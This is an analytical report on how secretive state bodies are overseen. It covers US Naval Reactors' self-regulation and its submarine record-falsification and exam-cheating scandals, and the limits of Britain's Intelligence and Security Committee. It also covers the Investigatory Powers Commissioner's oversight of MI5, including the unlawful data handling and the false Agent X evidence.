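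NASA's evidence is also limited because its team learned about Naval Reactors mainly from a handful of meetings with the office's own staff. One of the office's managers signed the report to verify that its description was accurate. The report is therefore a good guide to the office's rules, but a weaker guide to how often people followed them. The Columbia investigators had found that NASA's briefings on its own safety culture "did not reflect reality", and an outsider who relied on briefings could have gotten a similarly wrong picture of Naval Reactors.

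In October 2003 testimony to Congress, published by SpaceRef, Bowman was careful to limit the comparison and said he was not qualified to suggest changes at NASA.

### The safety record and who has checked it

By 2003 the program had put reactors in 210 ships, and those reactors had run for a combined total of more than 5,400 years. The program reported no reactor accidents in that time. A serious accident would probably have been hard to hide, since it could have injured a crew or contaminated a port. Smaller problems would be easier to hide, because the public relies largely on the program's own figures for radiation exposure, waste and releases.

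Praise from other agencies is often based on the same figures. In a letter to Bowman, DNFSB (2002) noted that people in his program received significantly less radiation than those in the Energy Department's programs as a whole. DNFSB (2003) wrote that the program's latest reports and the NASA study "clearly demonstrate" its commitment to protecting the public. The Board had relevant expertise, but the letter did not describe any inspection by the Board.

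The GAO checked the program much more thoroughly in the early 1990s. According to NASA, GAO staff spent 14 months examining its laboratories and sites and had "unfettered access" to people, facilities and records. They read more than 1,700 of the roughly 12,000 incident reports from the program's land-based reactors and reviewed three years of field office audits, a total of 919. They told a House panel that they had found no significant deficiencies and that nearly all the problems in the audits were minor.

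The review is good evidence that the office's inspectors were checking the laboratories closely, and that cleared outsiders could examine a secret reactor program. But it was a single review more than thirty years ago, and it is weaker evidence about warships at sea, where the program's best-known failures have included falsified records.

Civilian nuclear regulators have a narrower role. The NRC and its expert advisory committee review the safety of each new class of naval reactor, using classified reports. The reviewers can compare a design with civilian practice, but Naval Reactors approves the final design. NASA described these reviews as the only outside assessment of the reactors' safety, apart from occasional work by the GAO. State and federal environmental regulators could audit matters that the law did not leave to Naval Reactors.

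Congress can rewrite the law that governs the office, question the director at hearings, or ask the GAO to investigate again. But a legislator who wanted to know whether a submarine crew was testing its reactor water properly would still have to rely on the Navy's findings.

### Falsified records on the USS Hampton

In October 2007 the Navy disclosed that the crew of the submarine USS Hampton had skipped required daily checks on its reactor for about a month and falsified records to hide it. The checks measured the chemistry and radioactivity of the reactor's water, according to HeraldNet's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks*. Bad water chemistry can corrode a reactor over time. The Navy removed the captain, Commander Michael Portland, because he had failed to catch the problem while supervising the crew, as the Los Angeles Times' *Commander of nuclear sub is relieved of duty after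 lapses* (2007) reported.

The Navy's later report described worse misconduct. Fox News' *11 aboard Navy sub disciplined for fraud cheating* said that crew members had falsified weekly chemical tests as far back as November 2006 and had also cheated on officer advancement exams. The Navy disciplined eleven people and found no damage to the reactor core.

The system worked in that other members of the Hampton's squadron discovered the missing checks during a routine examination, but by then the crew had been falsifying results for most of a year. Rules that require a captain to report problems are of little use if his sailors invent the readings. This was a failure by misleading, but the people who misled the regulator were several levels below anyone with a duty to write to the director.

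### Exam cheating on the Memphis and at Charleston

In 2010 the Navy found widespread cheating on nuclear exams aboard another submarine, the USS Memphis. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy investigating a cheating scandal of its own* (2014) reports that sailors received answers by email and took tests without supervision, and that some asked officers for the answer keys. The Navy removed the captain and disciplined about a dozen others.

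Navy officials described the cheating on the Memphis as a rare case. Former submarine officers disagreed in Fox News' *AP Enterprise exam cheating scandal hits Navy sub*, saying it was not uncommon for sailors to get answers or hints beforehand. They blamed commanders who competed to show off their crews' skill and made the exams so hard, and so remote from the actual work, that sailors bent the rules. The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'* (2012) reported that the inspector general of the Atlantic submarine force had investigated a complaint about cheating and rejected the claim that it was pervasive.

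Another cheating ring was already operating at the Navy's reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors trained on two retired submarines whose reactors still ran. In February 2014 the Navy announced that it was investigating about 30 of the site's 150 watch-standers, who supervise a reactor during a shift. They had allegedly cheated on the exam that qualified them to teach others, according to *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School* (2014).

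By August the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors, and ten others were under criminal investigation. Admiral John Richardson, then the director, told the Associated Press that the ring had gone undetected for at least seven years (PBS, *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring*, 2014). *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that a file of old exams and answers probably went missing between 2004 and 2006, and that sailors passed it around, partly through personal email. The answers stayed useful because the exams hardly changed from 2004 until a chief petty officer reported the cheating.

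If headquarters kept to its two-year schedule, its auditors visited the site about three times while the ring was operating. They should have been able to notice that the exams were nearly the same each time. The Navy found out because one sailor came forward, which reflects well on that sailor and perhaps on the office's culture, but is little evidence that its audits work.

Richardson ordered the investigation himself. He said he had expected to find cheating elsewhere but became convinced that it was confined to one unit, according to CBS News' *Navy kicks out 34 for cheating on nuclear training tests*. He also said there was "never any question" that the reactors were operating safely. He may well have been right on both points, and the punishments were severe. But he was also responsible for the training program, and the exams contained classified material, so few people outside the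 Navy could have checked his conclusions.

### Does self-regulation work here?

Supporters can argue that the arrangement works because the same office designs the reactors, trains the crews and writes the safety rules, so it cannot blame anyone else if a reactor fails. Its engineers were supposed to treat their decisions as their own for the rest of their careers, and the crews who helped test a new reactor then lived beside it. An outside regulator might know less about the reactor, and having one might tempt the builders to leave safety to someone else. The laboratories warned their staff that outside reviews did not reduce their own responsibility.

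That argument is persuasive for senior engineers but weaker for junior sailors. The office has an enormous interest in preventing an accident, but a sailor who expects to fail an exam has a more immediate interest in getting the answers. Skipping one water test is also very unlikely to cause an accident. So someone has to check the sailors' work without relying on the records they write.

Having one office both build and regulate reactors cannot by itself explain the good record, because the Energy Department had a similar arrangement at its nuclear weapons plants, which led Congress to create the Board. According to the Department of Energy's *Meeting Summary* (2003), the Board observed at a 2003 hearing on safety oversight that the department was owner, customer and regulator at once, and that these roles sometimes competed.

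Several other conditions helped Naval Reactors regulate itself. All its managers had technical training, including the head of public communications. The director usually stayed long enough to deal with the results of a decision. The main contractors received a fixed fee on top of their costs, with no bonus for finishing early, and the two laboratories worked only for Naval Reactors. Neither the contractors nor the laboratories could gain customers by getting a reactor to market before a rival.

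Naval Reactors' success probably also comes partly from its technology and experience. Naval reactors have large safety margins and usually give operators time to respond when something goes wrong, whereas a fault on the shuttle could quickly become a disaster. The office had also spent half a century improving similar designs. An organization that copied only its management rules should therefore expect less success.

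The arrangement also depends heavily on the director. A good one can hear bad news from a shipyard and order a repair without asking anyone's permission. If a director stopped listening, engineers could still write dissents, but they would go to that same director. The NRC would not necessarily see them unless they concerned a new design, and the GAO would have to seek them out.

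## Why can ministers refuse information to Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee?

The law that entitles the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) to request information also gives ministers two grounds for refusing. Unlike the director of Naval Reactors, the ISC's members have no part in running what they oversee, but they depend on ministers for much of the information they see. The Prime Minister nominates them, has a say in which operations they may investigate, and can remove passages from their reports.

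### What the committee can demand

The ISC oversees Britain's three intelligence agencies: MI5, which works on domestic security; MI6, which gathers intelligence abroad; and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. It also oversees intelligence units in three government departments. Parliament created the committee in 1994 and strengthened its powers in the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. Its nine members come from the Commons and the Lords. The Prime Minister must consult the Leader of the Opposition before nominating members and cannot nominate ministers. Each house then appoints its own members, and the members elect their chair.

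Nomination gives the Prime Minister considerable influence, but it has not always produced the chair the government wanted. In July 2020 Boris Johnson's government favored Chris Grayling, but Julian Lewis, another Conservative member, voted for himself and won with the support of the Labour and Scottish National Party members. The government removed Lewis from the parliamentary party until December, but he remained chair until 2024, according to the Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee*.

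The committee may examine the agencies' spending, administration and policy whenever it likes. It can look into a particular operation only if it and the Prime Minister agree that the operation is over and is of significant national interest, if the Prime Minister asks it to investigate, or if the agencies volunteer the information. It has a right to demand information only in the first two cases, so even when an operation is over, it cannot insist on seeing the file without the Prime Minister's consent.

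Suppose the Prime Minister agrees that the committee may investigate an MI6 operation that went wrong five years ago, and the committee asks for the file. The head of MI6 must either provide it or tell the committee that a Secretary of State, a senior cabinet minister, has decided to withhold it. Before 2013 the agency heads could refuse on their own authority. A schedule to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* now gives the minister two possible grounds:

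- The information is "sensitive", and the minister considers that the committee should not have it, in the interests of national security. Sensitive information includes details of sources, methods and particular operations, and material from a foreign government that does not consent to its disclosure.
- The minister would think it proper to withhold the information from an ordinary House of Commons committee, for reasons that go beyond national security.

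Almost any operational file contains sources or methods, so the first ground depends mainly on the minister's judgment of what national security requires. The second is harder to justify. Parliament set up the ISC so that a few of its members could see what ordinary committees can't, yet this ground lets a minister withhold from the ISC what they would withhold from an ordinary committee. It could plausibly cover legal advice, or officials' private advice to ministers. In deciding what is proper to withhold, the minister must consider the government's own guidance on civil servants' evidence to committees.

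The provision doesn't require a minister to give reasons and provides no appeal. It also lets the minister withhold a document from the whole committee, which the US Energy Secretary cannot lawfully do to the nuclear safety board.

### How the Russia report was delayed

The Prime Minister has a separate power to make the committee leave material out of a report if publishing it would harm the agencies' ability to do their jobs. Before the report reaches the Prime Minister, the agencies check a draft for factual errors and then ask the committee to remove any such material. If the committee rejects a request, the head of the agency may argue for it in person.

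Before using this power, the Prime Minister must consult the committee, and the committee must disclose in its report that it has left something out. It marks each gap with asterisks. The Act sets no deadline for the Prime Minister's answer, and the ten-day limit the committee asks for is only a convention.

The committee began an inquiry into Russian interference in British politics in 2017. It sent its report to Johnson in October 2019, but he had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved for an election in early November. He cleared it after the election, but by then there was no committee to publish it. The government took until July 2020 to get a new committee appointed, which published the report that month.

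The Institute for Government wrote that the delay seemed to be about the committee's conclusions, not secrets. The timing supports that view, since Johnson cleared the report soon after the election. By waiting, he kept it from voters before they voted, without having to use his power to remove anything from it. The gap between committees then delayed publication by another seven months.

Other reports have also been slow to appear. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) blames the agencies for "entirely unnecessary delays" to an inquiry into international intelligence partnerships. The committee began that inquiry in 2019 and published its report in December 2023. It finished a report on Iran in November 2023 and was still completing the checks with the government in March 2025. The 2024 election caused part of this delay, but the checks had already lasted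 six months by then.

### The rendition inquiries

Rendition is the transfer of a prisoner from one country to another outside the normal legal process. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA sent terrorism suspects to secret prisons and to countries that practiced torture. The ISC investigated whether British agencies had helped, and its 2007 report largely cleared them. A court case brought on behalf of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States held at Guantánamo Bay, later revealed that the committee had written the report without seeing 42 relevant documents.

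Whether officials withheld the documents or failed to find them, the committee was misled and gave the public an assurance based on incomplete evidence. The 2013 Act might not prevent this from happening again. It gives the committee a stronger right to ask for documents, but the agencies still search their own files.

The committee later began a second inquiry and read tens of thousands of original documents. It also wanted to question officers who had been involved at the time, but Theresa May's government refused access to key witnesses. In 2018 the committee concluded that it could not finish the inquiry properly and published what it had found. In more than 200 cases, British officers had kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that those services were mistreating a prisoner.

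The refusal exposed a gap in the committee's powers. The 2013 Act entitles it to information but does not let it summon anyone. The committee may learn from a document that an officer heard about a beating, but not why he kept sending questions or whether his superiors had told him to. The US Senate's study of CIA interrogations also relied on documents, but the senators could at least threaten a subpoena.

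There is a reasonable argument for shielding junior officers from questions about policies their superiors set. But the committee took its evidence in private and could have kept the officers' names secret. It had already seen what they wrote down, so interviews would have revealed few new operational secrets. Interviews might also have cleared some of the people involved.

### The unrevised memorandum

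The 2013 Act directly gives the committee authority over the three agencies, and a memorandum of understanding with the Prime Minister extends that authority to the rest of the government's intelligence work. The original memorandum covered seven organizations: the three agencies, two units in the Cabinet Office, and one each in the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office. In 2020 ministers used a letter to add the National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations.

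The government presented the memorandum as a way to keep the committee's remit up to date. One minister promised Parliament that the committee would oversee "substantively all" of central government's intelligence and security activities, and another said a memorandum was much easier to change than a law. But changing it requires the Prime Minister's agreement, and no Prime Minister had revised it by the time the committee published its annual report in December 2025.

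In 2018 the government adopted the Fusion Doctrine, which spread national security responsibilities to departments that had not traditionally had them, such as those for business and education. The memorandum did not cover the teams that took on this work, so they fell outside the committee's agreed remit. Ordinary Commons committees could question these teams but could not routinely handle classified material.

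The results can be odd, as with the Investment Security Unit, which works with the intelligence agencies and advises on whether foreign takeovers of British companies threaten national security. The government moved the unit from the business department into the National Security Secretariat, a part of the Cabinet Office that the ISC already oversees. But the Commons committee on business and trade remained responsible for scrutinizing it.

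In 2023, Parliament tried to amend that year's National Security Act to make the government revise the memorandum if the Act led to new security teams. Ministers opposed the amendment, then offered a weaker version that required them only to start considering a revision within six months. They wrote to the ISC to say they had begun on May 28, 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved and the committee ceased to exist.

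The committee maintains that it should oversee all intelligence and security work, whether or not the memorandum lists the team responsible. That follows from what ministers promised in 2012 and 2013, but the Act limits the committee's wider remit to activities set out in the memorandum, so a department that refused to cooperate could cite the Act. The government refused none of the committee's requests, but it still reduced the share of security work that the committee could see.

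### Staff on the Cabinet Office payroll

The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, employs the ISC's staff and sets its budget. This made some sense in 1994, when the committee oversaw only the three agencies. In 2013 the committee also took on two Cabinet Office units, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat, so it now oversees part of the department it depends on.

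Both sides agreed at the time to move the committee's staff to Parliament. When that proved impossible, they left the staff where they were, with promises of safeguards. The committee says that the Cabinet Office has "completely ignored" those promises in recent years and put the staff under exceptional pressure.

The committee's resources fell as the organizations it oversees grew.

| | 2013 | By 2025 |
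|---|---|---|
| ISC staff posts | 15.1 | 9 |
| ISC annual budget | £1.84 million | £1.425 million |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation staff | Just over 50 | 116 |
| National Security Secretariat staff | Just over 100 | More than 233 |
| Home Office's Homeland Security Group staff | Just over 500 | 1,229 |

The ISC figures in the second column are for the 2024/25 financial year. They amount to a 40 percent cut in posts and a 23 percent cut in funding, before inflation. The organizations the committee oversees were together spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The committee also struggled to fill the posts it had, partly because its staff had less flexible working conditions than other civil servants. It reported that staff shortages, together with problems over its governance and remit, had at times left it unable to perform its legal duties.

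Gaps in membership made this worse. The committee dissolves whenever Parliament does, and after the 2024 election a new one was not formed until mid-December, more than six months after the previous one ended. Like the US nuclear safety board, the ISC depends on the head of government to nominate members promptly.

In March 2024 the committee voted unanimously to seek an independent office with its own legal status. Shortly before that year's election, the Deputy Prime Minister agreed to add 15 temporary posts to the original 15.1, but officials did not act on this before Parliament dissolved. In May 2025 Lord Beamish, the committee's new chair, warned that without more money it would "not be able to keep its doors open", The Record reported. Officials confirmed the extra posts in writing later that month.

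In July 2025, Keir Starmer became the first prime minister to meet the committee since December 2014. Prime ministers had met it every year for its first two decades. Beamish called the meeting "a very positive reset" in the committee's *Press Notice Following the Committee's Meeting with the Prime Minister*. Starmer agreed to the extra resources and promised to explore all options for making the committee independent and to work with it on its remit.

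Lewis's *Cabinet Office* (2026) reproduces a Commons exchange from the following February. Lewis, by then the committee's former chair, pressed the government to let the committee's staff leave the Cabinet Office. Darren Jones, the minister responsible, replied that the complaints about interference dated from 2023, before Labour took office. He said the government had increased the staffing budget and was considering whether someone else should employ the staff. The complaints Lewis had quoted did date from 2023, but the Cabinet Office cut the committee's budget again, to £1.363 million, in April 2025, nine months after Labour came to power.

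### The Mandelson papers

In February 2026 the House of Commons gave the ISC a power over government documents that the committee does not have over its own reports. On February 4 MPs demanded the government's papers on the appointment of Peter Mandelson, a former Labour minister, as ambassador to Washington. They had questions about his vetting and about what officials knew of his links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They made the demand through a Humble Address, a formal request to the monarch that the government treats as binding.

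Ministers wanted to withhold anything that would harm national security or international relations. Under a compromise, they had to refer those papers to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which would decide what to publish. The committee met Cabinet Office officials on February 10 to discuss what it needed to do this. The Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, was due to attend but became unavailable at the last minute, according to the committee's *Press Notice* (2026).

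On February 26 officials confirmed in writing that no one in government, including the Prime Minister, could overrule a decision by the Intelligence and Security Committee to publish, as Bennett reported in *PM cannot overrule committee on release of Mandelson papers, officials confirm*. The committee considered its first document on March 5 and approved the redaction officials had proposed. One document is weak evidence, but it suggests that the members did not treat their new power as a reason to publish everything.

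The government released papers on March 11 and June 1 but withheld others at the request of the Metropolitan Police, who were investigating Mandelson on suspicion of misconduct in public office. His lawyers said he was cooperating and wanted to clear his name. On November 5, Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, wrote to Beamish that the police had agreed to let the government release some of the withheld papers. Little (2026) expected to publish them before Christmas, after officials had checked whether any needed to go to the ISC for redaction.

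The arrangement applies only to these papers, and only to redactions for national security or international relations. The committee has no power over the documents the police want withheld. Still, ministers accepted that nine cleared members of Parliament could make the final decision on whether to publish sensitive government papers. There seems to be little reason not to trust the same people with the final decision on their own reports.

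### The case for ministerial control

The government defends the present rules. An MP asked whether it would let the ISC summon witnesses and punish intelligence officials who misled the committee. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied in the written answer *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026) that the 2013 Act was designed to give the committee the access it needs while protecting national security, and that the arrangements "remain fit for purpose".

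Supporters of ministerial control can also argue that ministers should decide what to disclose because they authorize much of what the agencies do and answer to Parliament for it. They will take the blame if a source dies or an operation fails because of a disclosure. Ministers also have to protect intelligence from other countries, which may share less if Britain shows it to people those countries have not approved. Keeping the committee away from current operations also leaves its members freer to criticize them afterwards, which would be awkward if they had discussed them in advance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, separately checks how the agencies use their most intrusive powers.

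These are good reasons for some kind of veto, particularly over live operations and foreign material. The risk of leaks from the committee looks small. Lewis told the Commons in May 2026 that it had never leaked in more than 30 years. He has an interest in defending its reputation, but ministers who wanted to restrict its access would have had good reason to publicize a leak. According to the committee's annual report, agency heads often describe its oversight as part of their "licence to operate".

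The security argument also does not apply to everything ministers control. It cannot justify the second ground for refusal, which covers reasons other than national security. It does not explain why the Cabinet Office should set the budget of a committee that oversees it, or why the memorandum should omit teams that already handle secret material. The committee has secure computers, storage and vetted staff, so making it responsible for those teams would give classified information to people Parliament already trusts with it.

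The government has nevertheless kept the same approach for new bodies. In June 2026 it proposed a Commons committee to examine spending on nuclear weapons and submarines. According to the Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, the Prime Minister would appoint the members, and the committee would be subject to "necessary controls".

### Reform by the end of 2026

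In June 2026, the Constitution Unit at University College London published *Watching the Watchers*, Andrew Tyrie's proposals for strengthening the ISC. Tyrie founded and co-chairs the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Extraordinary Rendition, which investigates Britain's role in rendition. The group's *Give Parliament's security watchdog teeth* (2026) summarizes his argument that restrictions imposed by successive governments have thwarted every effort to find out the truth about Britain's role.

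Tyrie is right that ministers stopped the second inquiry before it could question the most important witnesses, but the inquiry still established a good deal from documents alone. A power to summon witnesses would address the 2018 refusal most directly. It would not have helped in 2007, when the committee needed a way to check the agencies' searches for itself.

Of its three promises from July 2025, the government has made the most progress on funding. In April 2026 Jarvis said that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase the committee had requested. On the other two, he said only that officials were working with the committee on "the best operating model for the future" and reviewing the memorandum. The committee expects that an independent office would probably require amending the 2013 Act. Neither an amendment nor a revised memorandum appears to have followed by the end of November.

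The same problem has come up again with new security work. Andy Burnham, who had by then replaced Starmer as Prime Minister, announced a National Centre for Information Defence to counter foreign disinformation. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch called for the ISC to oversee such work, and complained in its *Response to Government announcing a National Centre for Information Defence* that the government had shut the ISC out of this field despite the committee's requests. Any new memorandum will need Burnham's agreement, and he was not the Prime Minister who made the promises of July 2025.

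## What can Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner see that Parliament cannot?

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner can examine secret surveillance while it is going on. His office reviews warrants before the agencies use them, inspects files afterwards, and can demand documents and access to computer systems. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee usually has to wait until an operation is over, and a minister may still refuse its requests. But MI5 misled the Commissioner in two serious cases, despite his stronger rights.

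Parliament created the post of Commissioner in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs how the state intercepts communications, hacks devices and collects data in bulk. The Commissioner must have been a senior judge. The Prime Minister appoints him for three years at a time and generally cannot remove him without a vote of both houses. Sir Adrian Fulford was the first, and Sir Brian Leveson succeeded him in 2019. The Commissioner's office, IPCO, oversees about 600 public authorities, from MI5 to local councils.

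### The double lock

Suppose MI5 wants to read the messages of a man it suspects of planning an attack. The Home Secretary may sign a warrant only if the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. Under a rule known as the double lock, a judicial commissioner, one of the senior judges who work under Leveson, must also approve the warrant before MI5 can use it, except in an emergency.

The judge reviews the minister's reasons by the standards courts use to review government decisions. A judge who refuses a warrant must explain why in writing, and the minister may ask the Commissioner to reconsider. In an emergency, interception can begin at once, but a judge must rule on it within three working days. For police hacking, a chief officer signs the warrant instead of a minister, and a judge must still approve it.

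IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) gives the number of decisions that judges made that year.

| What the judges considered in 2024 | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants to intercept particular targets | 3,059 | 1 |
| Warrants to hack particular devices | 3,036 | 8 |
| Warrants to keep and search large personal datasets | 159 | 1 |
| Other bulk warrants, and warrants to examine bulk material about particular people | 289 | 0 |
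| Intrusive surveillance, such as bugging a home | 515 | 0 |
| Requests to keep confidential legal material | 144 | 3 |
| Requests for data to identify a journalist's source | 13 | 0 |

The judges refused 13 of about 7,200 applications, or roughly 0.2 percent. This could mean the agencies prepare their applications carefully or the judges are lenient, and the figures cannot show which. The refusals alone understate the judges' influence, because judges also asked for more information in 93 cases, and in most of them the applicant got approval after supplying it or revising the application.

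Most surveillance decisions never reach a judge. Public authorities issued 363,656 warrants and authorizations in 2024, and 95 percent of them were for communications data, which shows who contacted whom and when but not what they said. IPCO's staff approve most of those requests. MI5 can also recruit and run an agent inside an extremist group without a judge's approval, so oversight of its agents depends mainly on inspections.

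### The power to demand information

Section 235 of the Act requires anyone who holds or has held a position in a public authority to give the Commissioner the documents and information he needs for his work. They must also help with his inspections, including by giving access to equipment and computer systems. No minister has a veto, and although the Commissioner must avoid harming national security, he judges for himself what would harm it. The CIA Director, by contrast, can halt an inquiry by the agency's inspector general on national security grounds.

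During an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, IPCO's inspectors noticed that applications for certain secret activities overseas referred to documents the inspectors had not seen. Officials refused to provide them. On July 3, 2024, the day before the general election, Foreign Secretary David Cameron also refused, because he considered the documents outside IPCO's remit. He offered a summary of his conclusions instead.

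No public authority had refused the Commissioner a document before. Leveson concluded that Cameron was wrong about the remit and sent the next Foreign Secretary a formal demand under his legal powers. The documents arrived in September. An ISC member could only have asked the minister to reconsider. But it took Leveson ten months and a change of government to get the documents, so it is unclear what would have happened if the minister had kept refusing.

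Leveson also used section 235 to settle a dispute with MI5. Under an agreement with the United States, British agencies can obtain messages stored by American companies, sometimes going back several years. MI5 did not think it had to tell the judges how far back each request went. Leveson disagreed and ordered MI5 and every other authority that used the agreement to provide the dates.

Leveson has less control over the rules themselves. He found that MI5 and GCHQ had not taken account of a restriction in the official code of practice when they invited companies to hand over communications data voluntarily. He accepted that strict compliance would be unworkable. The government then dropped the restriction from the new code, which took effect in June 2025.

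He also depends for money on the Home Secretary, who signs MI5's warrants. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before. In October 2024 the office had already cut the number of judges from 15 to 13 and their annual commitment from 90 days to 80, reducing the total days available by 23 percent. IPCO said this would not affect the service it provides on warrants, but warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

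### How an inspection works

IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Before inspectors examine MI5's use of agents, MI5 sends them a complete list of the agents it authorized during the period. MI5 can point out cases that may need attention, and inspectors also choose cases themselves (IPCO, 2025). The list makes it hard for MI5 to hide an agent's existence, but inspectors read only a selection of the files.

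The inspectors compare the records with the law and the codes of practice. Members of a panel of outside technology experts sometimes join the inspectors. IPCO sends the agency a draft report to check for factual errors, then gives the agency's head a final version with recommendations. On later visits, inspectors check whether the agency has followed the recommendations.

The public mostly learns about this work from the Commissioner's annual report. He sends it to the Prime Minister, who consults IPCO and then decides whether to leave anything out for reasons such as national security. Leveson submitted the 2024 report in July 2025, and Parliament received it in December. In earlier years he had also written separately to the Prime Minister about matters too sensitive to publish, but he saw no need to that year.

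Agencies must report their own errors to IPCO, and a rise in reported errors can be a sign of better checking. The three intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 the year before, and MI5 accounted for 203 of the 333. More than half of MI5's errors involved large personal datasets, and most of those were typing mistakes found because MI5 had tightened its audits. MI5 also found that it had failed to cut off access to one covert camera in time, so it checked its other cameras and reported ten more cases.

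The Act counts an error as "serious" only if it caused a person significant harm or prejudice and telling them is in the public interest. IPCO found no serious errors in 2024. It investigated nine cases in which police had gone to the wrong address while trying to help someone in crisis, and decided that the people there had not suffered enough harm. Four errors met the definition in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). Because the test is harm to a particular person, an agency could mishandle an entire database without committing a serious error.

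### The data MI5 should have deleted

The law requires MI5 to limit how many copies it makes of intercepted material and how many people can see it, and to delete it once MI5 has no lawful reason to keep it. Ministers and judges take these safeguards into account when they decide whether a warrant is proportionate. MI5 was not following the safeguards on part of its computer network. It could not be sure what data it held there, who could open it or whether anyone had deleted it on time.

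MI5 told Fulford, then the Commissioner, about the problem in February 2019. Home Secretary Sajid Javid gave Parliament a brief account in May. The next month, court papers from a case brought by the civil liberties group Liberty indicated that people inside MI5 had known about the problem for about three years.

Fulford sent in inspectors and ruled in April that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully. He could not reconcile what MI5 had told the judges about its safeguards with what it had known at the time. He allowed new warrants only after MI5 had changed how it handled the data, and he supervised the system more closely than usual.

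Liberty and another campaign group, Privacy International, took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. In January 2023 the Tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019, and blamed serious failings at senior levels. It also found that the Home Office had missed clear warning signs from late 2016, and that Home Secretaries had acted unlawfully by issuing warrants without making adequate inquiries. But the Tribunal declined to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data, because it thought this would damage national security.

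The double lock did not expose the problem, because the minister and the judge relied on the same inaccurate description of MI5's safeguards. Inspections also missed it. IPCO began work in September 2017, and for almost 18 months its inspectors had a legal right to examine the system but did not know that anything was wrong with it. IPCO's table of MI5 errors lists none under "systems" for 2017 or 2018, and 13 for 2019. MI5 did eventually report the problem itself. Establishing the scale of such a fault can take time, which might excuse a delay of months but hardly one of years.

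An agency may also not know what it has lost, and even inspectors with full access cannot trace a device that nobody recorded properly. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to account for portable devices, such as USB sticks and laptops, that could hold surveillance data. Each was missing a considerable number, though most of those had encryption or a PIN. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026), citing IPCO's next annual report, reported that three years later GCHQ still could not say how many it had lost and estimated the total was "in the thousands". GCHQ called it a record-keeping problem and said it had since fixed it. IPCO did not claim that any device had reached an adversary.

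### The false evidence about Agent X

In June 2020, MI5's head of communications told the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone that a neo-Nazi, now known publicly as X, was an MI5 agent. MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny who its agents are. X's former partner, known as Beth, accused him of abusing her.

The government later went to court to stop the BBC from identifying X, and an MI5 witness gave evidence that the service had followed its policy. MI5 relied on the same false account when Beth brought a claim against it in the Tribunal. She could not see key evidence because X's role was still officially secret, according to BBC News' *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*.

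IPCO had never reviewed X's case before January 2022, when MI5 wrote to it about the BBC's plans. Its inspectors examined the file in detail that August. They found that MI5 had kept poor records and had not met its obligations for the safety of X and the people around him. They also concluded, correctly, that MI5 had told the BBC about X. BBC News reported that the papers they reviewed included an official record authorizing a departure from the policy. A later investigation found that nobody had obtained proper authorization, but the record was still strong evidence of the disclosure.

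MI5 disputed this finding when it checked the draft report in February 2023. IPCO asked for proof at a meeting in April, and Leveson asked again in writing in December. MI5 had no records from the time to support its denial, but it gave firm assurances and sent copies of its evidence to the High Court. De Simone had not said in his court statement that MI5 had confirmed X's role. Leveson removed the finding from the final report, which he sent to MI5 in March 2024, and strengthened the criticism of MI5's record-keeping.

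IPCO later said that whether MI5 had told the BBC was not material to its inspection, because MI5 should have kept a clear record either way. That is a fair point about record-keeping, but the question was central in court. The High Court evidence also added little to MI5's assurances, since both came from MI5. IPCO would have been safer keeping the finding and noting that MI5 disputed it.

In this case, the inspectors had the access they needed and read the file correctly, but they could not make MI5 admit what some of its officers already knew. Similarly, nobody had told them about the stored data.

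According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the truth came out in late 2024 because De Simone produced notes and recordings of the conversations. MI5 and the Attorney General accepted in January 2025 that the evidence was false. In July the High Court found that MI5 had misled two courts, the Commissioner, and the security-cleared barristers who represented the BBC's interests in closed hearings. BBC News' *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence* quotes the judges as writing that the facts seemed to have been "extracted from, not volunteered by, MI5". *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025), a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament, notes that the judges also found serious flaws in the investigations that followed MI5's admission.

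### The Commissioner's investigation

The High Court recommended that Leveson lead a new investigation. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2025) also asked him to examine how MI5 had responded to Beth's claim and to IPCO's own questions. The Prime Minister formally ordered the inquiry in September 2025, and Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring, led it. IPCO's role was slightly awkward because it had been one of the victims and had withdrawn a correct finding, but it already had the clearances and legal powers that another investigator would have needed. IPCO's *Agent X Progress update* (2025) reports that Goldring's team obtained many documents that the courts had not seen.

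IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarizes Goldring's findings. The officer who spoke to De Simone knew throughout what he had done but failed to report it. Others at MI5 knew too, and X's file contained evidence that should have prompted further questions. MI5's lawyers did not explain the duty to be candid with the court because they assumed that everyone who contributed to its witness statements understood it. When MI5 assured IPCO for the second time that it had followed its policy, it relied on what it had already told the court and the cleared barristers. Each repetition made the false account look better supported, though nobody had checked it properly.

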